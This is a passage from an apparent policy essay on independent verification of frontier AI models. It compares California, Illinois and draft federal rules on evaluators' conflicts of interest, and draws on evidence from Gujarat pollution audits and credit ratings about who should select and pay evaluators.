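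Fathom also kept supporting the bill after it lost the features that would have helped a certifier most. The Assembly committee's analysis of July 2026, written after the liability protection was removed, still names Fathom as the sponsor and does not mention any plan by Fathom to become an IVO. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that Fathom and McNerney's office both describe the measure as the first state framework of its kind. Fathom's continued support suggests that it wanted more than a protected market, though the final law still lets IVOs propose their own methods and charge the companies they assess.

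The final law drops the original bill's oddest feature, a requirement that the state designate a minimum number of IVOs. If Fathom applies for designation, the agency will have to decide whether sponsoring the law is a conflict of interest. It probably isn't under the statute, which concerns ties to the assessed company. The agency may also consult IVOs and auditors while it writes the designation criteria, so other applicants could influence the rules too.

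*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, that outsiders should evaluate AI systems. But hiring an IVO is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can choose not to. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### How AB 1405 lost its cooling-off period

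AB 1405 has more detailed rules on ties. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025. The original version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recommended amendments to tighten the restrictions on moving between auditors and the companies they audit. The next version also barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) states that both bans are meant to prevent possible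 collusion.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows what happened to these rules in the final text.

| Tie | Bill as of April 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Seeking, negotiating or accepting a job banned only during the audit |
| Having worked for the company | Auditor could not audit a recent employer for 12 months | An individual with a material role in the matter under audit must wait 12 months |
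| Financial interest | Banned, apart from payment for the audit | Banned if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned if the auditor materially designed, built or ran it for the company |

The Legislature removed the post-audit cooling-off period. An auditor can apply for a job at the company right after signing a report, provided that the two sides have not discussed it before. The ban on negotiations does not address an auditor's unspoken hope of such a job. A 12-month wait would have delayed that reward and made it less certain.

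Keeping the waiting period would have made it harder to staff a small field. The earlier bill also had to expressly override California's general ban on contracts that stop people from working for whomever they choose. Those may have been reasons to shorten the waiting period or limit it to the people who led an audit, but the final law has none.

The cooling-off rule for former employees remains in a narrower form. Suppose an engineer left OpenAI eight months ago after designing its tests for cyber capabilities. An auditor could not assign her to an audit of those tests for another four months. A former colleague who worked on advertising could join the audit at once, unless the colleague's tie to OpenAI failed the general test of independence. The distinction seems sensible because the engineer would be judging her own recent work and her friends' work. It is less convincing for a former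 senior executive who had no part in the cyber tests but still admires the company and owns its shares. Even the shares would disqualify the executive only if they failed the general test.

The narrower rule is also clearer about whom it covers. The 2025 version applied to "the auditor", which the bill defined as a person, partnership or corporation. Read literally, it might have covered a firm the company had hired but not an employee of that firm who used to work for the company. The rule in the final law covers fewer jobs but applies to each individual assigned to the audit, which closes what could have been a large loophole.

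The general test bans an auditor with a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count by itself. The test covers more kinds of tie than the 2025 ban on financial interests, including friendships and long business relationships if they are close enough, but it replaces a fixed rule with a judgement. An auditor with $500 of a developer's stock would clearly have broken the 2025 rule but probably passes the general test, and an auditor with $50,000 might argue that it passes too. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could turn the general test into specific limits.

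Of these rules, only the ban on auditing one's own work bears directly on who writes criteria. An organisation that designed a developer's test for biological risks would seem unable to audit whether that test works as a control. SecureBio, which built a private benchmark with xAI, could face this problem if it audited xAI's use of the benchmark. The ban covers only work done for the audited company, so an auditor could still apply a public benchmark it had written, even if its reputation depended on developers taking the benchmark seriously.

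### What the register will show

California will publish each auditor's name, contact details, certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure in a register. The procedure must name any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for the auditor's claims that its methods are accurate. None of these items covers who owns the auditor, who its main clients are or where its staff used to work, so readers could not use the register to check its ties to developers.

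Auditors must give their reports to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. The report must describe the audit's limits, including gaps in evidence or access, which would help the company's board more than the public. Most enforcement will have to start with an insider reporting misconduct. The agency must give people a way to do this, and auditors may not stop their employees from using it or punish them for doing so. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General.

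It is unclear how much frontier testing AB 1405 will cover. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would probably count. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus might not, because it measures what the model can do rather than whether the developer's controls comply with the law. SB 813 adds to the uncertainty by letting an IVO register without auditing legal compliance. An IVO that only measured dangerous capabilities might then not be subject to AB 1405's rules on employment and self-review, and would have to meet only the looser criteria in SB 813. Capability tests would often matter more to a threshold than a compliance audit would.

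The rules will also have little effect unless someone commissions audits. Several California bills, including an early version of SB 53, would have required outside audits of AI systems, but the Assembly committee found in July 2026 that none had become law with that requirement intact.

### The exemption for accountants

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence standards if they comply with California's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and that body's standards for assurance work. The law also exempts them from its detailed requirements for audit reports if the report covers the same subject matter.

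CalCPA (2026), the professional society for California's accountants, had asked for something like this. It urged lawmakers to build AI assurance on the framework that accountants already use, and warned against allowing providers without comparable independence and ethical standards. The request was in the profession's commercial interest, but it also had merit. Accountants have long experience of checking the companies that pay them and, unlike most AI evaluators, they hold a licence that they can lose for breaking the rules.

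The exemption is unusually broad, however, because it covers the whole list of standards, including the requirement that an audit team have the necessary expertise and any further independence standards the agency adopts. If the agency banned auditors from owning any shares in a developer, an accounting firm could follow its own code instead. The firm would still be bound by professional competence rules, but a team might meet those general accounting rules without knowing how to test a language model for deception.

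Accountants also have a different regulator. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records that the Board had warned that the bill could produce inconsistent audits, overlapping responsibilities and higher costs. The final arrangement avoids having two bodies discipline the same accountant, but two auditors could do the same job for the same developer under different rules about their ties to it.

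### What business groups objected to

Business groups that opposed AB 1405 argued mainly that AI auditing was too young to regulate. The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) argued that the field lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources. The group preferred risk management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company studies the likely effects of its own system. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the bill premature and costly, and said it set no meaningful professional requirements for auditors.

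The lack of a framework for auditors' conduct is an odd reason to oppose a bill that would create one. The Assembly committee took a similar letter from the Chamber and other trade groups as evidence that California first needed rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. The final law partly addressed the complaint by adding rules on competence, self-review and professional judgement. It also gave the agency two more years to prepare.

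The objection about standards is harder to answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Appropriate standards don't exist for many frontier risks, so an auditor will have to choose or invent its own criteria. But waiting for the field to mature may mean waiting indefinitely, because auditors need customers before they can develop. The Assembly committee noted in its 2025 analysis that New York City's law on automated hiring tools had already created work for several AI audit firms. This is encouraging evidence that auditors will be available, but it doesn't show that they could audit frontier risks well, because checking a hiring tool for bias is much easier than finding out whether a model could automate AI research.

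The Alliance's better argument against SB 813 was that legislators should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and only then create verifiers. It also pointed out that the law requires no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of an IVO's methods. A state designation could therefore make a weak test seem credible. And because courts may treat an audit as relevant, companies might feel pressure to get one even though it is legally voluntary.

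TechNet, another trade group, worried about conflicting state rules and cited Ohio's IVO proposal (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5. Different rules would be expensive for a company that operates in every state. They could also let a developer present approval under the most lenient state's rules as equivalent to approval under the strictest.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

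Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Like California's SB 53, it requires each developer to write, follow and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The main difference, according to the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis, is that SB 315 requires an outside auditor to check compliance every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

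The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The report must explain any material deviation, assess the developer's internal controls, and describe the methods and information the auditor used. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, list their conflicts of interest, and explain how the auditor managed those conflicts. Neither California law requires this much disclosure about individuals.

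The public may not see the list of conflicts, though. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report, while the developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings. Conflicts of interest are not findings in the ordinary sense, so a developer could plausibly leave them out of the summary. Officials could then use the list to question an audit, but outside researchers who might recognise a name and know about a tie that the auditor missed would not see it.

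An auditor's independence cannot make up for a bad threshold. For example, a developer's framework might require stronger safeguards once a model solves 60% of the tasks on a test of biological knowledge. If its new model solved 65% and the developer had not added the safeguards, an honest auditor would report a deviation. But if the developer had set the threshold at 80%, the same auditor, with the same access and no ties to the company, would find that it had complied. Readers could not learn from an audit of compliance whether the developer had good or bad reasons for choosing the higher figure.

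The audit is still valuable because developers sometimes fail to follow their own rules. xAI released a coding model that missed the honesty limit in its framework, and an auditor would have had to explain that deviation and the company's reasons for it. But a developer that expects a strict audit has an incentive to write vaguer promises, such as "We will weigh all relevant evidence," which is much harder to break than a numerical limit. A strict auditor can therefore lead developers to write worse criteria, unless someone else can reject frameworks that are too vague.

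### A federal draft that reaches adequacy

The Great American AI Act would give outsiders some of that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft for comment, not a finished bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to retain one twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and records.

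According to the Assembly committee's analysis, these IVOs would verify that a developer complies with the Act and assess the adequacy of its framework, its governance and the way it monitors and reduces risks. An IVO could presumably use the adequacy assessment to report that a capability threshold was too high, which an auditor limited to compliance could not do. The developer would still write the threshold, but the IVO would also judge it.

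If CAISI defined "adequate", a government body would help write the criteria that developers' thresholds must meet. If each IVO defined it, developers could look for the IVO with the loosest definition. The draft directs CAISI to set standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, but leaves the content of those rules to the agency. CAISI already relies on developers for access to unreleased models, so it would have its own reason to stay on good terms with them while writing independence rules for IVOs.

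The table compares the draft with the three state laws.

| Measure | Who writes the criteria | Who approves the assessor | Who pays | Rules on ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The IVO proposes its own tests and metrics | State agency designates IVOs | The assessed company may pay market rates | No payment linked to results, and no dependence on the assessed company |
| California AB 1405 | Industry standards where available, otherwise the auditor | Auditors register with a state agency | The audited company may pay | General impairment test, no job talks during the audit, limited 12-month wait, no self-review |
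| Illinois SB 315 | The developer writes the framework, and the auditor follows accepted audit standards | The developer retains the auditor | The law has the developer retain the auditor | Conflicts and their management disclosed in the audit report |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer writes the framework, and the IVO assesses its adequacy | CAISI licenses IVOs | The draft has the developer retain the IVO | CAISI would write them |

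In every row, the developer can choose its own assessor. A licence or register excludes organisations that fall below some minimum standard, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of those that qualify. Independence rules about ties to a particular company do little to prevent this, because an assessor with no such ties can still be lenient towards every developer.

Anthropic proposed its own federal rule in the same month as the draft. The Assembly committee quotes Anthropic's plan, which would require developers to engage an evaluator that has no financial interest in them and whose reviewers have no major conflicts. The evaluator would publish its view of the developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the overall risk assessment, and the developer could restrict little beyond confidential information. This would be stricter about share ownership than SB 813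 and far more open than AB 1405. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately called for mandatory outside testing of models above a certain level of computing power, and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. Such a rule needs a standard that the developer cannot rewrite, and none of the three state laws provides one.

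## Who selects and pays the evaluator: proposals and field evidence

All of these laws and bills leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. An evaluator's next contract can therefore depend on whether its last report pleased the developer, even if the law bans payment tied to results. Changing who chooses the evaluator can help. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors became about 80% less likely to report a false pass after researchers assigned them to factories, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check their readings. Several proposals would bring similar arrangements to AI, but nobody appears to have tried one.

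### What a strict report costs

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million per assessment and rehires it 90% of the time after a lenient report but 40% of the time after a strict one. (These figures are invented.) The evaluator's expected income from the next assessment is then $900,000 after a lenient report and $400,000 after a strict one. A strict report therefore lowers its expected income by $500,000, even though the fee for each assessment doesn't depend on the findings.

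The gap grows if the relationship continues. An evaluator that is always lenient can expect nine more assessments before the developer drops it, worth $9 million. One that is always strict can expect two-thirds of an assessment, worth about $670,000. An evaluator that believes the odds are roughly like this has a reason to be lenient even if the developer never threatens it.

If an administrator instead picks the next evaluator at random from ten qualified organisations, the evaluator has a 10% chance of getting the job whether its report is strict or lenient. Its expected income from the job is $100,000 either way, so it loses nothing by being strict. It earns less from this developer, but the administrator can also assign it to other developers.

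The calculation would be the same if the developer paid the $1 million but the administrator chose the evaluator. If a central fund paid and the developer chose, strictness would still cost $500,000. In this example, who selects the evaluator therefore matters more than who pays.

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency without rewarding careful work. An evaluator could run half the tests, guess the results of the rest and be just as likely to get the next job. Re-checking some reports can fix this. Suppose a place in the pool is worth $2 million in future fees, and the administrator re-checks 20% of reports and expels any evaluator it catches being lenient. A lenient report then costs the evaluator up to $400,000 in expected fees, and a developer would have to offer more than that to buy leniency.

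### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of change in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

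The old audit system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

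The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random draw, 233 moved to a new system for two years and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
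- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check plants in the old system so they could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

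| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found few plants in the old system actually in that range, although a plant might aim for it to save money. Their auditors reported that 93% met the particle limit, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still placed far more readings in that range than the colleges did.

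About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Better audits therefore changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings also shrinks the average effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think that those readings were real.

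In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. This suggests that screening evaluators is not enough on its own to secure independence, because a check on shareholdings, family ties or past jobs would have given the same result for a firm under both systems.

### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore does not show how much each contributed to the improvement, or whether an AI law that created a central fund but left out the re-checks would achieve the 80% reduction.

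Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the new system, so there is some separate evidence on its effect. When it began, pollution readings in the new system's audits jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the old system. That suggests accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but every plant in the new system got it at the same time, so something else could have changed that year. The evidence on re-checks is tentative, but auditors in the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently re-checked one of their plants.

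Duflo and colleagues expect each part of the audit reform to work badly alone. If a central pool pays auditors but plants choose them, plants can still look for a lenient one. If plants choose their auditors and someone re-checks a few readings, auditors can still win work through a reputation for leniency. If auditors are assigned but the fee is less than the cost of the work, they can't afford to take measurements.

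Applying the result to AI also requires a limit that the company being evaluated did not write. The auditors in Gujarat compared a physical measurement with a legal limit, which the plant had not written. An AI evaluator may have to use a threshold that the developer wrote, and reasonable scoring rules can give very different answers, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a re-checker disagreed with the first evaluator, one of them might be careless or biased, or both might be honest but using different scoring rules. A re-check would therefore need the same model version, the same access and a scoring rule fixed in advance.

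### What credit ratings add

Many people who write about paying AI evaluators compare them to credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The two largest agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For about four years, they rated many of the same bonds for different payers.

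*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's bond ratings with those of Moody's, which began charging issuers first. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A healthier economy would not easily explain this, because it should also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain.

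In an earlier summary of the work, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, roughly equivalent to one bond in five moving up a category. The rise lowered the yield, the return investors demanded, by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The effect is modest, but a small bias could still change the outcome for a model close to a threshold.

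The study shows that ratings rose, but it doesn't establish that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid it. The pattern across bonds makes a conflict of interest the more likely explanation, but the study was not a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat.

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that several studies have found that the payment model affects average ratings, despite the usual defence of issuer payment. That defence is that a rating agency's business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it. The argument is probably weaker for AI. Bonds default often enough for investors to check an agency's ratings against actual defaults, but a model that could help cause a catastrophe may never do so. An evaluator could therefore be far too lenient for years without anyone finding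 out.

Changing who pays can also introduce a new bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings can lean towards the paying client's position, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the bias. For example, a fund that already owns a company's bonds would usually prefer a good rating. The AI equivalent might be a hospital chain that pays for an evaluation of a model its software is built on. The chain wants the model to be safe, but it also wants to avoid having to replace the model.

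Lucas (2023), in the self-published paper *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that this inflates them, but denies that ending issuer pay would be enough to make ratings accurate. Evaluators who no longer have a reason to be lenient still need a reason to be accurate, so the re-checks and pay for accuracy in Gujarat may have mattered as much as the central fund.

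Evidence from credit ratings supports the claim that the way experts are paid can shift their judgement, even at large firms with reputations to protect, but it is weak evidence of how large the shift would be in AI. Rating agencies have many issuers as clients, while a frontier evaluator may have three or four, so losing one would hurt the evaluator more.

### A compulsory fund with its own administrator

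The most detailed AI plan comes from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026 by Uma Kalkar, Rumman Chowdhury and two colleagues. Companies would pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluator. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee rises with the expected work, such as the number of model families and how complex they are to assess.
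2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kind of work.
3. A fund administrator collects the fees and invites bids. It belongs to the oversight body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs have a role.
4. Each IVO bids with a plan that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needs.
5. A committee whose members serve fixed terms, declare conflicts and recuse themselves where necessary oversees the assignments. It compares prices only among bids that are technically good enough, and can rotate the work among them.
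6. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed stages, such as delivering its evidence. It pays no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

A company could object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not because it expected a harsh report. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not easily favour evaluators whose conclusions it liked.

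The plan includes re-checks like Gujarat's. The oversight body would review a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and the results would affect later assignments. A reserve would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The plan does not set a re-check rate, though, and a 2% chance of review would deter much less than a 20% chance. The plan also bans IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, so a developer could not use such contracts to reward a friendly evaluator after the fee is fixed.

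Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing funding models, but these are better precedents for collecting money than for assigning evaluators. American public companies must fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees their auditors, but they still hire and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees that support the review of their products by the regulator's own staff. The closest match is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay.

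Two of the proposal's four writers may also have a conflict of interest. They organise a forum that develops shared methods for testing AI in real use, and one of the fund's five budgets would give grants for reusable methods. They disclose the forum, and the grants would be open to others, but they would still have an interest in how the administrator divided the money.

### A voluntary fund

In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a simpler plan that would not need a new law. Leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital expenditure on general-purpose AI into an "AI Assessment Fund". They estimated that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels of the time. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would receive $150 million a year, about twice the total commitments that METR announced in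 August 2026.

The fund would select and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Assessors would have to rotate after a fixed period with one company. Rotation seems sensible, but it would not achieve much if developers still had a say in who came next. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when nearly a third of its auditors' readings were false passes.

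Because payment is voluntary, the pressure might move from the assessor to the fund. Suppose three companies pay equal shares and one threatens to leave after a harsh report. The assessor's fee is safe, but the fund could lose a third of its income, and its managers might prefer assessors who cause less trouble. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it initially put in, but the Board depends on Meta to add more.

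A voluntary fund could reduce this risk by requiring several years' payment in advance and long notice before leaving. It could also start much sooner than a compulsory one. Koivula and Tlaie expected a voluntary fund to need stronger standards, insurance and liability law in the long run.

### Limits on dependence

Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards that could work while developers still pay their auditors. One is that an audit firm should not get a "material" share of its revenue from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees.

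Those limits would be hard to meet in frontier AI. An evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% of its revenue from each, and it would need at least seven to bring every client below 15%. There may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. The paper accepts that the limit may have to be higher for AI, but an evaluator that got 30% of its revenue from one developer would still have a lot to lose if that developer left. The paper also suggests that evaluators could find work outside frontier AI, which would reduce their dependence on any one developer.

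To keep scarce experts available, the paper proposes stricter rules on shares for lead auditors than for the rest of the team. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, while other members could keep such stakes if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor might then only be a front for a conflicted specialist. It suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

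None of this changes who selects the auditor. Brundage and colleagues do not think that banning payment for favorable results is enough. They want progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026 but do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Their options include levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or by businesses that use the AI models.

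One option is for insurers to select and pay the evaluator, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer mainly cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish the two. Capability thresholds mostly concern the larger kind of accident.

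### Scholl's objection

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors in a market will compete on speed and cost, whatever the market's designers intend. He was answering Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored California's IVO bill. In the version Scholl criticises, the government sets safety standards for outcomes and licenses IVOs. Developers that opt in must obtain certification from an IVO and get some protection from lawsuits in return.

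Suppose two licensed IVOs both meet the government's minimum requirements. One takes 20 working days and charges $1 million, while the other takes five days and charges $400,000. A developer racing to release its model will choose the second. The first must copy its rival or lose the work, even if its tests are much better at finding danger.

In many markets, customers would counter the pressure for weak standards. Builders might like weak fire codes, but buyers want buildings that are safe from fire. Scholl doubts that AI customers will do the same, because they would not bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Some might even see a developer's choice of a quick, undemanding IVO as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

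Licensing evaluators would not solve the problem either. The American government had certified the rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If an agency refused a top grade, the bank selling the securities could go to a competitor, so an honest agency would have lost business at once. The penalties for dishonest agencies came years later and never threatened their survival.

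Kalkar and colleagues cite Scholl's account of the crisis but draw a different conclusion, which is to keep the IVOs and stop companies from choosing among them. Scholl anticipates this reply, since randomly assigning raters was one remedy discussed for the rating agencies. He argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs invent better tests.

That part of his argument is too strong. Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but they still competed on accuracy because the most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter. IVOs could also compete to enter the pool or to qualify for particular kinds of work. Random assignment removes competition for the developer's approval, which is the kind that creates the conflict of interest.

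Deciding what to reward is much harder for AI evaluators than for Gujarat's auditors, whose readings could be compared with other readings from the same outlet. Paying for agreement with a second AI evaluator might encourage everyone to use the same conventional test, and an IVO that found a new danger could look inaccurate because nobody else had found it. An administrator could pay separately for new methods and reserve accuracy bonuses for results that others should be able to reproduce. Bidding on price would still create some of the pressure Scholl describes, but only among bids that had already passed a quality check.

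Scholl's objection is weaker against the law California passed, because the Legislature removed the liability protection, which makes a lenient audit worth less. But the developer still chooses the IVO. If Scholl is right that evaluators will do no more than the standard requires, it also matters more who writes the standard.

### Who would write the criteria

A fund can make an evaluator financially independent of a developer without changing the developer's threshold. The proposals are much clearer about who pays than about who decides how dangerous a model must be to trigger safeguards.

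| Proposal | Who selects the evaluator | Who writes evaluation criteria | Who writes capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed market, as Scholl describes it | The developer | Government sets outcome standards, and IVOs compete on methods | Government, if its outcome standards are specific enough |
| Kalkar and colleagues | The fund administrator | A standards body sets minimum requirements, and each IVO proposes a plan | Not clearly assigned |
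| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | The fund approves methods with input from industry, academia and nonprofits | Not assigned |
| Brundage and colleagues | No single model recommended | Auditors, using laws, standards, company commitments and expert advice | Partly developers, since audits check their stated policies |

Kalkar and colleagues would limit the power of evaluators. They worry that a small group with similar views would concentrate on the risks it already cares about, so they would not let IVOs decide which risks warrant regulation. Lawmakers would decide which systems need outside evaluation, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. An IVO's findings would count as evidence, and regulators, courts or others would decide the consequences.

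That separation leaves nobody assigned to set the capability threshold, the test result that should trigger stronger safeguards. Someone should set it before the result is known, because a regulator that decided afterwards would face pressure from a developer with a finished model to sell. If nobody else set a threshold, the developer's own would remain the obvious one to use.

The bidding process would also make the committee that oversees assignments a threshold author, perhaps unintentionally, because it would partly choose the test when it chose between bids with different scoring rules. Companies and IVOs could give technical advice on the request for bids, so they might influence the criteria without a vote. The committee's recusal rules should therefore cover ties to methods as well as to companies, and publishing the reasons for choosing one plan over another would help.

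In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would help set the list of approved methods. Developers know which tests are feasible, but if a fund chose assessors independently and then restricted them to methods acceptable to industry, developers would still have influence over the evaluations. To stop the industry from capturing the body that would oversee auditors, Brundage and colleagues want its board to include many people from outside both AI development and auditing. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members.

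### Nothing like this has been tried in AI

The fund administrator and several other bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan do not exist. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund already pools money, and an independent organisation ran it at first, but it awards research grants rather than assigning evaluators to Forum members' models. Government institutes come closer to the plan because taxpayers fund their work, but they still depend on developers for early access to models.

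An experiment on the scale of Gujarat's would be difficult. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. At that rate, five developers would release around 30 models a year, and a trial that assigned evaluators to half of them would cover 15. The Gujarat experiment included 473 plants, and its researchers still could not test each part of their system separately.

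Re-checks would be easier to try than a fund because they don't change who pays. Evaluators could let another organisation re-score a random 20% of their test records, using the scoring rules the evaluators had fixed in advance, and publish how often the two scores differed. Developers would have to allow the second organisation to see the records. The results would show how much scores depend on who applies the rules, but not whether developers had chosen lenient evaluators or whether the tests were any good.

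## Embedded evaluators, access and control over publication

A central fund could pay evaluators without any developer's permission, but only the developer can give them an unreleased model to test. The developer also sets the deadline, writes the confidentiality terms and decides whether to invite the evaluator back, so an evaluator that refuses its money still has a lot to lose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, hears this from evaluators, whom she describes in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* as careful "because we want them to let us back in". She asks what they avoid saying as a result.

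METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it has still limited what it publishes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what future assessors can see and publish. But many readers would have wanted those comparisons most of all, and an evaluator can leave them out without any company asking it to.

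*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats freedom to publish as one of three conditions for independence. An evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep working over time. The study therefore counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them.

### Six days inside OpenAI

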